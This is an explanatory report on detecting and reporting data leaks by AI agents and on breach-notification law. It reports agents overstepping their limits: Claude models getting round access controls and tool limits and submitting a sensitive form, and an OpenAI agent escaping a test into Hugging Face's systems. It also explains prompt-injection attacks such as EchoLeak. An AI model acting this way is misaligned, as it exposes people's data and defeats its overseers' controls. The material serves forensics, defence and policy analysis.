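# Detecting and reporting data exfiltration by AI agents after it has happened

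## How a data leak by an AI agent happens and becomes known

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, often many in a row, to complete a task. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and manage email, and this work exposes the agents to restricted data. In security, exfiltration means the movement of data to a place or person not authorised to have it, whether by accident or theft.

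Detecting and reporting a past data leak by an AI agent draws on two older practices, computer forensics and breach notification. In computer forensics, investigators reconstruct events from stored records. Breach notification is a legal duty to tell a regulator, the people affected, or both about a data breach. Agents make both harder because an agent can take many steps with nobody watching, and a company other than the one that lost the data may hold the record of those steps.

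### How an agent works and what it leaves behind

Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD, defines an agent in its guidance *Inteligencia artificial agéntica desde la perspectiva de protección de datos* (2026) as a system that uses language models to fulfil an objective. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts from universities and industry, similarly describes an agent as receiving a goal and working through a series of steps to reach it, whereas other AI systems mostly handle a task in one exchange or a few. An incident involving an agent is therefore a sequence of many events, and an investigator who sees only the last one may misread the incident.

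The model only produces text. Ordinary code around it, known as scaffolding, gives it the user's request and a description of the available tools. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a request to do something such as read a file, run a command or send an email. The scaffolding carries out the call and returns the result to the model as text. This cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer.

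Data can also leave through tool calls. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, describes this method in *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*. Sensitive information goes into the parameters of a call that looks legitimate, such as one that sends an email, creates a document or updates a customer database.

Usually one organisation, the developer, makes the model and another, the deployer, runs an agent built on it, though one organisation can be both. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer is also the model provider, and the text of each step passes through its systems. A transcript is the stored record of one agent run. It contains the inputs, the tool calls, their results and, if someone has kept it, the reasoning that the model wrote before acting. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, value this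 reasoning as evidence but warn that it does not always match the process that produced the action, so a transcript is better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it.

A model receives web pages, emails and documents as text, just as it receives the user's request, so it can mistake their contents for instructions. In prompt injection, someone exploits this by placing instructions in material that an agent will read, and the agent follows them.

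### Reachable, read, sent and received

News reports use "leak" for four different things, each of which must be proved separately: that someone or something unauthorised could access the data, that it read the data, that the data left the system, and that somebody received it.

*Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that in March 2026 an internal agent gave an engineer at Meta faulty guidance. The resulting change made a large volume of company and user data visible for about two hours to employees who would not normally have access. Meta said that the data did not leak outside the company. The incident establishes only that these employees could have opened the data, and access records would be needed to determine whether any of them did.

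When an agent reads a file, the scaffolding copies the contents into the model's input, which often goes to another company's servers and may also be saved in a transcript. Data can therefore end up in new places before the agent has sent anything to anyone. Whether those copies are unauthorised depends on what the deployer and the model provider have agreed.

Sometimes it is not known whether anyone received the data an AI agent sent out. In a large recent case, reported in *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026), AI coding agents put more than 13,000 screenshots into public code repositories. Some showed customer records and unreleased features. Anyone could have downloaded the images, but their presence in the repositories does not reveal who did.

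Receipt is easiest to prove when the recipient comes forward. *On April 2, the AEPD learned of the leak* (2026), from a Catalan outlet, reports that the AEPD sent documents containing names, identity numbers and handwritten signatures to the wrong person. The agency learned of the error on 2 April 2025, when the recipient formally reported it. An AI agent that misdirects an email creates the same situation, though none was involved in this case.

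The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre tells investigators to ask separately which documents the system accessed, which tools it called, and whether data was sent out through emails, uploads or automated web requests. Data can also leave without the model having read it. For example, an agent can attach a file to an email by name, so a transcript may prove that the file left without containing any of its data.

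### Three routes to a leak

In the first route, an outsider uses text to hijack the agent. Ezell and colleagues work through the case of EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot's model reveal private information without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. In August 2026 Microsoft patched another flaw, found by researchers at the security firm Varonis. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in the organisation's AI incident monitor, describes a specially crafted link that could let an attacker extract user data. Both findings show that an attack was possible, but neither establishes that one took place.

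In the second route, the agent exceeds its instructions while pursuing a task, and no outsider needs to be involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives several examples from the company's own work with its Claude models. Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that required an access token or a fee, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its web-reading tool. Anthropic rated the real-world impact as minimal, but the examples show an agent both obtaining data by getting past an access control and passing data on by submitting a form.

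The Meta case only partly fits this route, because the agent gave the advice and a human made the change. Pustozerova and colleagues treat autonomy as a spectrum, from an agent whose work a person approves to one that acts continuously without anyone's approval. They recommend recording the agent's position on that spectrum at the time, since the same harm can occur with or without human approval.

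In the third route, an attacker uses an agent as a tool. On 14 September 2026, AEPD's *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales* announced the first breach notification the agency had received for an attack carried out with an AI agent. The agent searched generic files for weaknesses, logged in, and then looked on its own for flaws in the application. It found one that let it change personal data and access invoices. Francisco Pérez Bes, who wrote the announcement, cautioned that these details came from the affected organisation's notification and that the agency still had to analyse them. *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the agency named neither the organisation nor the model.

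Who holds the useful evidence depends largely on how the leak happened. If the agent was hijacked, the decisive evidence is the planted text, which may have existed only briefly in the agent's input. If the agent exceeded its instructions, the best record is the deployer's own transcript, so the organisation responsible is also the one best placed to discover the leak. A victim of an attacker's agent has its own server logs, but only the attacker and possibly the model provider have the transcript. The same event can also look different to the organisations involved. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke out of an internal test and entered the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, which saw an intrusion by an unknown party, while for OpenAI it was a case of its own agent exceeding its limits.

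### From leak to public record

Six things normally have to happen before a leak enters the public record. The leak leaves a trace, someone looks at the trace, someone establishes which agent acted and whose it was (attribution), the victim hears of the leak, the public hears of it, and an incident database lists it. An incident database is a public collection of reported harms or near-harms involving AI systems.

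Cases drop out at every step, and the losses compound. If four in five cases made it through each step, about 262 of every 1,000 leaks would reach a database, compared with about 16 if only half did. Both rates are invented for illustration, and the true ones probably differ a good deal from step to step.

Records of a leak may be deleted before anyone discovers it. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default. Short retention protects privacy, but a deployer who discovers a leak in the sixth week may find that the provider has already deleted its copy.

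Even when traces of a leak survive, they can go unread. Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests on 23 July 2026. The review was a response to OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*. The earliest incidents Anthropic found at first dated from April. It found another, from January, only in August, when it had held the evidence for about seven months. The first search had missed a set of transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

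Attribution can fail even when the victim has noticed an intrusion. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took about ten days after the agent's escape to recognize that the activity was its own, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*. By then, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to the FBI.

Knowing about a leak does not guarantee prompt notice, either. The AEPD's misdirected documents came to light in April 2025, but formal notification took more than five months, until 9 September, apd.cat reported. The cause and recipient were known, and the responsible party was itself a data protection regulator.

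Public accounts often leave out the details that would let outsiders check them. Anthropic notified the government agencies whose websites its models had acted on, but did not name the organisations involved publicly, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That choice is defensible, but it means that someone whose data was on one of those systems cannot find that out from the published account.

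Incident databases are the last step, so they inherit all of these gaps. The OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database, another public collection, take their cases from news articles, as Ezell and colleagues point out, so a leak that no journalist covers is likely to be left out. The databases can also include a flaw with no confirmed victim, as with the Copilot entry. These problems make the small number of known cases hard to interpret. Pustozerova and colleagues note that there is extensive research on attacks against AI systems and agents but relatively few documented operational incidents, and they cite studies showing that attackers prefer cheaper methods such as phishing. That may well explain the low count, but the count would also be low if many leaks never reached the public record.

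### An example: the wrong Jon Marsh

Suppose that Harrow Tools, an invented wholesaler, runs an agent that can search its file store and send email from employees' accounts. One Monday a sales manager asks it to send the current customer list to Jon Marsh at the mailing house. The agent makes four tool calls:

1. It searches the file store for the customer list.
2. It opens the first 20 rows of a spreadsheet to check that it has the right file.
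3. It looks up "Marsh" in the address book and gets two results.
4. It emails the whole file, with the names and phone numbers of 3,100 customers, to a Jon Marsh who works for a former supplier.

The agent then tells the manager that it has sent the list to Jon Marsh. The manager sees the expected name and moves on.

Nothing triggers an alert, because the agent had permission to open the file and send email, and only the recipient was wrong. The model read 20 rows, but the agent sent 3,100. Whether Marsh received them is still unknown, because his company's mail server may have accepted the message for a mailbox that nobody checks. Five parties now hold some of the evidence.

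| Holder | What it holds | What it cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The manager's request, the 20 rows, the tool calls the model requested and any written reasoning, if the provider has kept them | Whether the email went out, or what the other 3,080 rows contained |
| Deployer (Harrow) | The transcript, the agent's permissions, and a manager who knows which Marsh was the right one | Whether anyone at the other end opened the file |
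| Email service | The sending account, the recipient's address, the time, and the other server's acceptance of the message | Whether the manager or the agent sent it, and whether the address was a mistake |
| File store | Which account opened which file and when, and perhaps earlier versions of the file | Where the data went afterwards |
| Recipient (Marsh) | The message, the attachment, and knowledge of whether he opened or forwarded it | That an agent sent it, or that nobody else received a copy |
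| No single holder | Fragments of the sequence | That Harrow's agent, contrary to the manager's request, sent these 3,100 records to a person who then read them |

Connecting the separate logs takes luck or preparation. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) makes the general point that a deployer's logs are better for understanding the agent's behaviour, and a tool provider's logs for understanding the tool's effects. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends using identifiers to link the records of one session. Without them, an investigator at Harrow has to match entries by time, across systems whose clocks may disagree. The email came from the manager's account, so an investigator reading the email service's log could easily blame the manager.

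The same leak could have started with an attack. An outsider could have planted an instruction in an earlier email, and an agent sorting the inbox could have obeyed it by adding the second Marsh entry to the address book. The file store and the email service would record exactly the same events on that Monday. Only the older email and the transcript of the run that processed it would distinguish the attack from a mistake.

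Harrow will find out fastest if Marsh writes back and asks why he has its customer list. If he deletes the message or quietly keeps the file, nobody at Harrow has a reason to open the logs.

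## Breach-notification law and what starts its clock, 2002 to 2026

In April 2002 intruders broke into a California state data centre and reached payroll records for about 265,000 state employees. The state noticed in May and told the employees later that month. In September California enacted Senate Bill 1386, the first general law requiring organisations to tell people that someone had taken their data. Legislators were concerned about identity theft, whose victims can limit the damage by closing accounts and watching their credit files, but only if they learn soon enough that their data was taken.

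The statute took effect in July 2003. A business that owns or licenses computerised personal information must notify each Californian whose unencrypted information "was, or is reasonably believed to have been, acquired by an unauthorized person". The trigger is therefore acquisition, so it is not enough that a stranger could have opened the file. Personal information originally meant a name together with data such as a Social Security number, a driver's licence number, or a bank account number with its password. Legislators later added medical data, biometric data and login details.

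In autumn 2004 the data broker ChoicePoint discovered that it had sold records to fraudsters posing as customers. In February 2005 it notified about 35,000 Californians, as California law required. After officials in other states objected, it also notified more than 100,000 people elsewhere. Other legislatures then copied the California model, and by 2018 all fifty states had a breach law.

### How the main regimes differ

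State laws still differ on what triggers the duty to notify. Some follow California's and require that someone has acquired the data. In New York and Florida, unauthorised access is enough, so a stranger who reads a record on screen without copying it can trigger the duty. Many states excuse an organisation from notifying if it concludes that harm is unlikely. Florida requires the organisation to put that conclusion in writing, send it to the state and keep it for five years.

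Since 2013, federal rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) have required health providers and insurers to presume that any impermissible access, acquisition, use or disclosure of unsecured patient data is a breach. They must notify unless they demonstrate a low probability that the data was compromised.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives the main duties to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A company that deploys an agent is usually the controller, and the model provider is often its processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. The GDPR defines a breach to include accidental or unlawful loss, alteration, disclosure and access, so a breach can occur even if the data stays where it is. Article 33 covers notice to the regulator, and Article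 34 sets a higher threshold for notice to the people affected.

In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule to protect investors that requires listed companies to publish a filing about any cybersecurity incident they judge material, meaning that a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important. A company must make that judgement without unreasonable delay, but the fixed deadline for filing starts only when it has done so.

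Under Australia's scheme, in force since February 2018, an organisation with reasonable grounds to suspect a serious breach must investigate, and should finish within 30 days. If it then has reasonable grounds to believe that serious harm is likely, it must notify.

| Regime | Trigger | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Reasonable belief that an unauthorised person acquired the data | Discovery of the breach, or notification of it | 30 days, since January 2026 | Residents, and the attorney general if more than 500 are affected |
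| New York | Unauthorised access or acquisition | Discovery | 30 days | Residents and several state agencies |
| HIPAA | Any impermissible access or disclosure, unless the holder shows a low probability of compromise | The day the holder knew, or would have known with reasonable diligence | 60 days; small breaches go to the government once a year | Patients, the federal health department, and the media if more than 500 people in one state are affected |
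| GDPR, Article 33 | Any personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Awareness | 72 hours where feasible | Data protection authority |
| GDPR, Article 34 | Likely high risk to people | Awareness | Without undue delay | People affected |
| SEC rule | An incident the company judges material | The judgement that it is material | Four business days | Investors, through a public filing |
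| Australia | Likely serious harm | Reasonable grounds to suspect a breach | 30 days to assess, then notice as soon as practicable | Information Commissioner and people at risk |

Harrow Tools, the invented wholesaler whose agent emailed 3,100 customers' names and phone numbers to the wrong Jon Marsh, would have different notification duties depending on where those customers live. In California, it would not have to give notice, because a name and phone number together are not personal information under the breach statute. In the EU, they are personal data and the email is an unauthorised disclosure. Harrow would have to notify the regulator unless it could conclude that a risk to the customers was unlikely, perhaps because Marsh had confirmed in writing that he had deleted the file. In Australia, it would probably not have to notify anyone, since disclosing a list of trade customers is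 unlikely to cause anyone serious harm.

### When the logs are missing

Suppose an outsider had a working login to a company's customer files for a month, and the company keeps its access logs for only a week. The company knows the outsider could have opened the files, but for most of that month it cannot tell whether they did.

Under an acquisition statute, this company may have nothing to report. New York's law lists signs of acquisition, such as someone having downloaded, copied or used the data, and signs of access, such as someone having viewed or altered it. A company without logs may have no evidence of either. A careful lawyer might still advise notice, because the outsider had a working login for a month, which could support a reasonable belief that they used it. But the company makes that judgment itself, and others would struggle to prove it wrong.

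HIPAA produces the opposite result. If the files were patient records and the company suspected that the outsider had opened them, the company would carry the burden of proof. It would have to assess at least four things: how sensitive and identifiable the data was, who received or used it, whether anyone acquired or viewed it, and how far the company had reduced the risk. Without logs, it could hardly tell whether anyone had viewed the data, so the presumption of a breach would probably stand. The federal health department's 2016 ransomware guidance applied the same logic to attackers who encrypt patient records. Encryption means that an unauthorised person has taken control of the data, so the holder must notify unless it can show a low probability of compromise.

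The European Data Protection Board, which includes the national regulators, noted in its 2021 guidelines on breach examples that sophisticated malware can edit log files. A controller that did not copy its logs to a separate server therefore cannot treat the lack of a log entry as proof that no data left. Because Article 33 of the GDPR requires notice unless a breach is unlikely to put people at risk, doubt about what happened generally favours notifying.

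An Australian court has penalised a company for relying on weak evidence that no data had been stolen. In February 2022 attackers broke into a business owned by Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company. Its contractor examined only a few of the affected computers and found no sign of data theft, and the company decided it did not need to report the breach. Months later the government's cyber security centre told the company that its data was on the dark web. The breach affected about 223,000 people. In October 2025 the Federal Court imposed penalties of A$5.8 million, made up of A$4.2 million for poor security, A$800,000 for the inadequate assessment and A$800,000 for notifying the Information Commissioner late.

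Under the SEC's rule, a company that has judged an incident material must file within four business days with what it knows, note what is missing and amend the filing later. But if the company cannot tell what an intruder took, it may never judge the incident material, in which case the four days never begin.

Where the duty to notify depends on data having been acquired, an organisation that deletes its logs early is less likely to have to notify than one that keeps them. Privacy law also gives organisations a legitimate reason to delete logs. Letslaw's *AEPD Guidance on the Use of Agentic AI* reports that Spain's regulator wants organisations running agents to limit memory and logs, pseudonymise records and set retention periods, among other measures. The advice is sound, but an organisation that follows it without thinking about investigations may delete the only evidence of a leak.

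### When a deployer becomes aware

Most breach-notification deadlines run from discovery or awareness of the breach. When an AI agent leaks data, the evidence may sit in a transcript for months before anyone reads it.

Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on notification, last revised in 2023, a controller is aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. It may investigate briefly after a first report, and the 72 hours do not run during that time. In one of the guidelines' examples, a controller is clearly aware once a third party tells it that they have accidentally received its customers' data and provides evidence. Harrow would likewise be aware on the day Marsh wrote back, however long its own transcript had been in storage.

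On a plain reading, an unread transcript does not start the European clock, because it gives nobody any degree of certainty that a breach has occurred. A deployer that never reads its transcripts may still be at legal risk, because the GDPR also requires appropriate security and the Board's guidelines expect controllers to be able to detect breaches promptly. Ireland's regulator went further in December 2020, when it fined Twitter €450,000, partly for late notice. Staff at Twitter's American company, the processor, had recognised a bug as a likely privacy breach by 3 January 2019. Because of an internal mistake, the Irish company, the controller, did not hear of it until 7 January, and it notified the regulator the next day. The regulator held that the Irish company should have been aware by 3 January at the latest, because it was responsible for having a process that worked.

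In the Twitter case, someone had read the evidence and understood it. Applying the same reasoning to transcripts that no person has opened would extend it further, and a regulator would probably find it easier to punish a deployer who left them unread for poor security than for late notice.

HIPAA comes closer to covering transcripts that nobody has read. Its clock starts when the holder would have known of the breach with reasonable diligence. If a hospital stores its agent's transcripts and never samples them, the government could argue that a diligent hospital would have found the leak in the first month, and that the 60-day notification period ended long before anyone looked. How often a diligent organisation would read transcripts is unsettled. An agent can produce more text in a day than its deployer's staff could read in a year, so the standard will probably depend on automated searches.

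HIPAA also attributes to the hospital what its staff and agents know, using "agent" in the older legal sense of a person who acts for another. An AI agent might write in its reasoning that it has opened records it should not have, but that note probably does not count as the hospital's knowledge, because the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American agency law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. An automated alert that reaches a member of staff is different, because that person knows what happened or would have known by reading the alert.

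In Australia, suspicion alone starts the 30-day assessment period. A look-back review, which searches stored transcripts for incidents that nobody noticed at the time, could therefore start that period as soon as it finds a suspicious run, before anyone has confirmed what the agent took.

### Whether a developer owes notice to its agent's victim

When an OpenAI agent entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI had the fullest record of the intrusion. A victim in that position could badly need a notice from the developer, but breach laws mostly do not require one.

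These laws place duties on whoever held the data when the breach occurred. California's law applies to businesses that own, license or maintain the information, the GDPR to controllers and their processors, and HIPAA to health organisations and their contractors. If a developer's agent takes customer records from another company, that company has suffered the breach and must notify its own customers and regulator. The laws don't require an intruder to tell the victim, presumably because legislators had in mind a thief who would be unlikely to comply, rather than an identifiable company that discovers months later that its own software broke in.

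If an AI agent takes data from one of its developer's customers, the developer may be that customer's processor, and Article 33 of the GDPR then requires it to notify the customer of the breach without undue delay. California similarly requires a business that maintains data for someone else to notify the owner immediately after discovering that an unauthorised person has acquired it. Both rules depend on an existing relationship with the developer, and a company that the agent broke into at random would not have one.

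The developer may also hold a copy of the data in its transcripts. If the GDPR applies and the developer decides what happens to that copy, it arguably becomes a controller of the data. Article 14 would then require it to inform the people concerned within a month, unless an exemption applied, such as disproportionate effort. That notice would go to those individuals, and the company that lost the data might not be told.

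If someone then stole the transcripts, the developer would have suffered its own breach and would have to give notice like any other holder.

Breach-notification statutes usually don't require a developer that finds the customer list of a company it has no relationship with in an old transcript to tell that company. The developer may have other reasons to do so, such as contracts, the risk of a lawsuit, or the newer laws on reporting AI incidents to governments.

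### Source code, credentials and statistics

Critics of breach law often point out that it binds only organisations that hold personal data, so it leaves out much of what an agent might leak. This is mostly true of the general privacy statutes. Source code is not personal data, apart from the occasional name or email address. Statistics about groups fall outside the GDPR if nobody can identify a person from them, and HIPAA exempts properly de-identified health data. Of the 13,000 screenshots that coding agents put into public code repositories, those showing customer records could trigger a duty to notify, but those showing unreleased product features could not.

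Breach-notification laws cover some stolen credentials but not others. California's statute covers a username or email address together with a password or security answer that opens an online account. Under the GDPR, a login that belongs to an identifiable employee is personal data. An access key that one program uses to connect to another usually belongs to no person, so its loss triggers neither law, even though a thief could use it to reach millions of records. A duty to notify would arise once someone used the key to reach personal data, and the organisation would need logs to discover this.

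Some other laws cover incidents whether or not they involve personal data. The SEC's definition of a cybersecurity incident covers any information on systems that a company owns or uses, so a listed company that loses valuable source code may have to disclose the loss. The loss must be material, which excludes most leaks, and the rule does not apply to private companies. The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity covers organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure. They must report significant incidents within 24 hours, with a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report after a month. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others.

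The claim is too broad if it refers to all reporting law. But a private company outside the NIS2 sectors could lose its entire codebase through an agent and not have to notify anyone, unless a contract required it.

### The agent-driven breach reported in Spain

On 14 September 2026, Spain's AEPD announced an agent-driven breach that an organisation had reported to it under Article 33 of the GDPR. The organisation said the attacker's agent had changed personal data and accessed invoices. The GDPR's definition of a breach includes both alteration and access, so the organisation did not need to prove that any data had left its systems. California's statute would have required a reasonable belief that the attacker had acquired the data.

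Francisco Pérez Bes, deputy director of the agency, warned that it had not yet analysed this account. *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (Markovic, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the attacker's use of a particular model does not mean that anyone had compromised the model or its provider's infrastructure, or that "the tool was designed to carry out malicious activities". He added that a single notification cannot establish a statistical trend, but considered it a significant sign that such attacks were no longer theoretical.

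Muncaster (2026), in *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*, reasonably infers that a person directed the attack, because the agency described the agent as an instrument for chaining the attack's phases together. He also quotes a security executive who took the case to imply that someone had bypassed an advanced model's safeguards, but the agency has not announced any such bypass. Neither Markovic nor Muncaster reports how the organisation knew that its attacker was an AI agent, which may not be evident from a victim's server logs.

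Hennis (2026), in *What Spain's First AI Agent Data Breach Actually Proves*, notes that the account omits the source of the login details and the number of people affected. He misreads Article 33 when he warns that a fast attacker uses up part of the 72 hours before anyone notices, because the period begins only when the controller becomes aware of the breach. A fast attack leaves less time to stop the damage but doesn't shorten the reporting period.

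The case is one among thousands. Monthly figures from the AEPD (2026) show 4,494 breach notifications in the twelve months to June 2026. The 3,030 received in the first half of 2026 exceeded the total for all of 2025. The agency investigates very few of them. According to apd.cat's *2,765 data breaches reported in Spain in 2025*, 11 of that year's cases were referred for investigation. The regulator usually gets only the organisation's own account, and an organisation that failed to recognise an agent's work would have reported an ordinary intrusion.

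### The proposal to change the GDPR's threshold and deadline

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. It would extend the Article 33 notification deadline from 72 to 96 hours and raise the threshold for notifying the regulator. A controller must now notify the regulator unless a breach is "unlikely to result in a risk", but under the proposal it would have to do so only if the breach was "likely to result in a high risk" (LexBlog, 2025).

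The proposal is not yet law. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two can negotiate a final text only after that. Until the changes take effect, the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold remain in force.

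The Council of the EU's June draft negotiating mandate (2026) kept both changes. Controllers would still have to assess and document every breach, including those they no longer reported. The European Data Protection Board would publish a standard form and lists of circumstances that do and do not usually create a high risk. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) and *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describe the October position as switching from a single EU reporting portal to national ones. Neither mentions the breach threshold or the deadline, so the June draft is the better guide to the Council's view on those.

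Support for the two changes comes partly from the regulators who would receive fewer reports. The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* backs both changes in a joint announcement with the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. The two bodies expect the changes to reduce the administrative burden significantly without weakening protection for individuals. In the same announcement they strongly oppose narrowing the definition of personal data, so they are not simply in favour of deregulation. Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* adds that they also support the common forms and lists.

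Spanish figures suggest that the higher threshold could remove about two thirds of reports. Of the 176 notifications the AEPD received in August 2025, organisations rated the likely consequences for people as low in 118 and very high in only four (AEPD, 2025). These ratings are the organisations' own, and severity is only part of risk. A regulator that investigates a handful of cases a year might prefer to receive fewer reports.

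The longer deadline matters less. A lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026) welcomes it but expects very little practical difference for most companies, because a first report will still be sketchy after 96 hours. It would matter even less for agents. Anthropic held the evidence of one incident for about seven months before finding it, and an extra day after discovery would not shorten such a delay.

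Opposition has mostly concerned the package as a whole. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026), from a European network of digital rights groups, calls for its complete rejection and warns that some amendments could weaken safeguards in practice. A more specific objection is that the higher threshold would make it harder for regulators to correct controllers' mistakes. Under Article 34, a regulator can order a controller to inform the people affected if the controller has wrongly decided not to. In the August figures, 43 notifications came from organisations that did not intend to inform those people, and the regulator could review their decisions because it had received the reports. If the duties to notify the regulator and the people affected both depended on the same judgement of high risk, a controller that underestimated the danger would tell neither. The regulator could then see the controller's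 internal record only if it already had some reason to ask.

The new wording would also change what happens when evidence is missing. At present, a controller that cannot tell whether an agent sent a file anywhere will struggle to argue that a risk is unlikely, so it should report. Under the proposal, the same controller could argue that it has no records indicating that a high risk is likely, so it need not report. That would move the GDPR towards the American acquisition statutes, under which an organisation with poor records can avoid having to report.

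This objection seems stronger than the regulators acknowledge in their announcement, at least for agents. Many leaks by agents will look minor individually, like Harrow's misdirected list, and a regulator would need reports of these leaks to notice that the same product kept causing them. Even the Spanish case might not have met the higher threshold, since the public account does not include how many people it affected or how sensitive their data was.

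## Why organisations keep breaches quiet

Breach laws mostly leave the organisation that lost the data to make the first judgement about whether it must report the breach, and reporting is expensive. The organisation has to send notices, answer regulators and often defend lawsuits. It may avoid these costs by staying silent, but it may pay far more if the breach comes out later.

For an organisation that considers only its own expected costs, silence is cheaper when

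D > p × E

Let D be the cost of disclosing a breach, p the chance that an undisclosed breach comes out anyway, and E the extra cost if it comes out rather than staying secret. Suppose D is 5 million and E is 30 million. If p is 10 per cent, silence has an expected cost of 3 million, which is 2 million less than disclosure. If p is 20 per cent, the expected cost of silence rises to 6 million, and disclosure is cheaper. The two options cost the same when p equals D divided by E, which in this example is one in six.

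These figures are invented, and a real company can only guess at p. The formula also omits the losses of the people whose data was taken, which affect the company's decision only if they lead to fines, lawsuits or lost business.

### Whether notices help the people who receive them

American states adopted their breach disclosure laws at different times, which let researchers measure the laws' effect. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used identity-theft complaints made to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, from 2002 to 2009. They could not simply count breaches, because disclosure laws increase the number reported. They compared the change in complaints in states that had adopted a law with the change in states that had not, and concluded that the laws reduced identity theft caused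 by breaches by 6.1 per cent on average.

An earlier version of the paper by Romanosky and colleagues sets out the method in full and estimates the laws' effect at 5.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.7 to 9.8. The complaints covered identity theft of every kind, including theft that began with a stolen wallet, so the researchers had to separate the effect of the laws statistically. The result was weaker when they measured complaints per head of population, and stricter laws had no greater effect than lenient ones. Many people may have ignored the notices. Fewer than 10 per cent of the 163,000 people offered free credit monitoring after the ChoicePoint breach accepted it.

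Later research has not resolved the matter, and *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) describes the laws' effectiveness as "far from settled". The identity-theft figures are also a poor guide to leaks of source code or access keys. In those cases another company often needs the warning, and it can cancel a stolen key within minutes of hearing about it.

### What listed companies withheld

*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises a study by Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne of attacks on listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. The study compared attacks that companies disclosed with attacks that they knew about but withheld until outsiders discovered them. In the month after news of an attack, share prices fell by an average of 0.72 per cent for disclosed attacks and 3.56 per cent for withheld ones.

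The researchers infer that companies hide their more severe attacks. Investors might instead have been punishing the concealment, but the researchers tried to control for that. They also found the same pattern in companies' own damage estimates and in an index based on the number and type of records stolen. The sample cannot include attacks that nobody discovered, so it doesn't directly measure how many companies hid attacks.

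The researchers estimated from the gap between the two share-price reactions that managers disclose an attack once investors see a 40 per cent chance that one has happened. Until suspicion reaches that level, investors mostly take silence to mean that nothing is wrong, but beyond it they mark the shares down anyway, and silence saves the company less. The 40 per cent measures investors' suspicion, so it is not the same as p in the formula.

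Companies usually justified their silence by calling the attack immaterial. The researchers think the real motive was probably fear of the lawsuits that follow disclosure almost automatically. They found no sign that an investigating agency had asked any of the companies to keep quiet.

In a follow-up study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers traded on their knowledge of attacks their companies had withheld. They did so less where state law clearly required the company to report than where managers could decide for themselves. This is a reason to be cautious about the EU's plan to require notification only when a controller judges that a high risk is likely.

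### The conviction of Uber's security chief

In 2014 a hacker found a key to Uber's data store in public code and downloaded records on tens of thousands of drivers. The FTC was still investigating that breach in October 2016 when hackers found similar keys in Uber's private code and breached the company again. By then Joseph Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, was Uber's chief security officer and had testified to the FTC about the company's practices.

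According to the appeal court's opinion, reprinted in the *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), the hackers had taken the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 people. Sullivan and his colleagues tracked them down, and Uber paid them $100,000 to delete the data and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement described the theft as research under Uber's bug bounty programme, which rewards people who report security flaws. Nobody told the FTC. In 2017 a new chief executive discovered that Sullivan had misled him about the breach. He fired Sullivan and made the breach public. The hackers had also taken the personal details of 57 million customers, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*.

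In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's proceeding and of misprision (concealing a felony). He received three years' probation, and the appeal court upheld the conviction in March 2025. Sullivan then petitioned the U.S. Supreme Court, and the docket for *Joseph Sullivan, Petitioner v. United States* (2026) lists the petition for the justices' conference of 25 June 2026.

Uber paid the hackers $100,000 to keep the breach quiet, and in 2018 it paid $148 million to settle with the states. Sullivan's conviction shows that the person who keeps the secret can also face a penalty that the company does not. The formula leaves this out because it treats an organisation as a single decision-maker.

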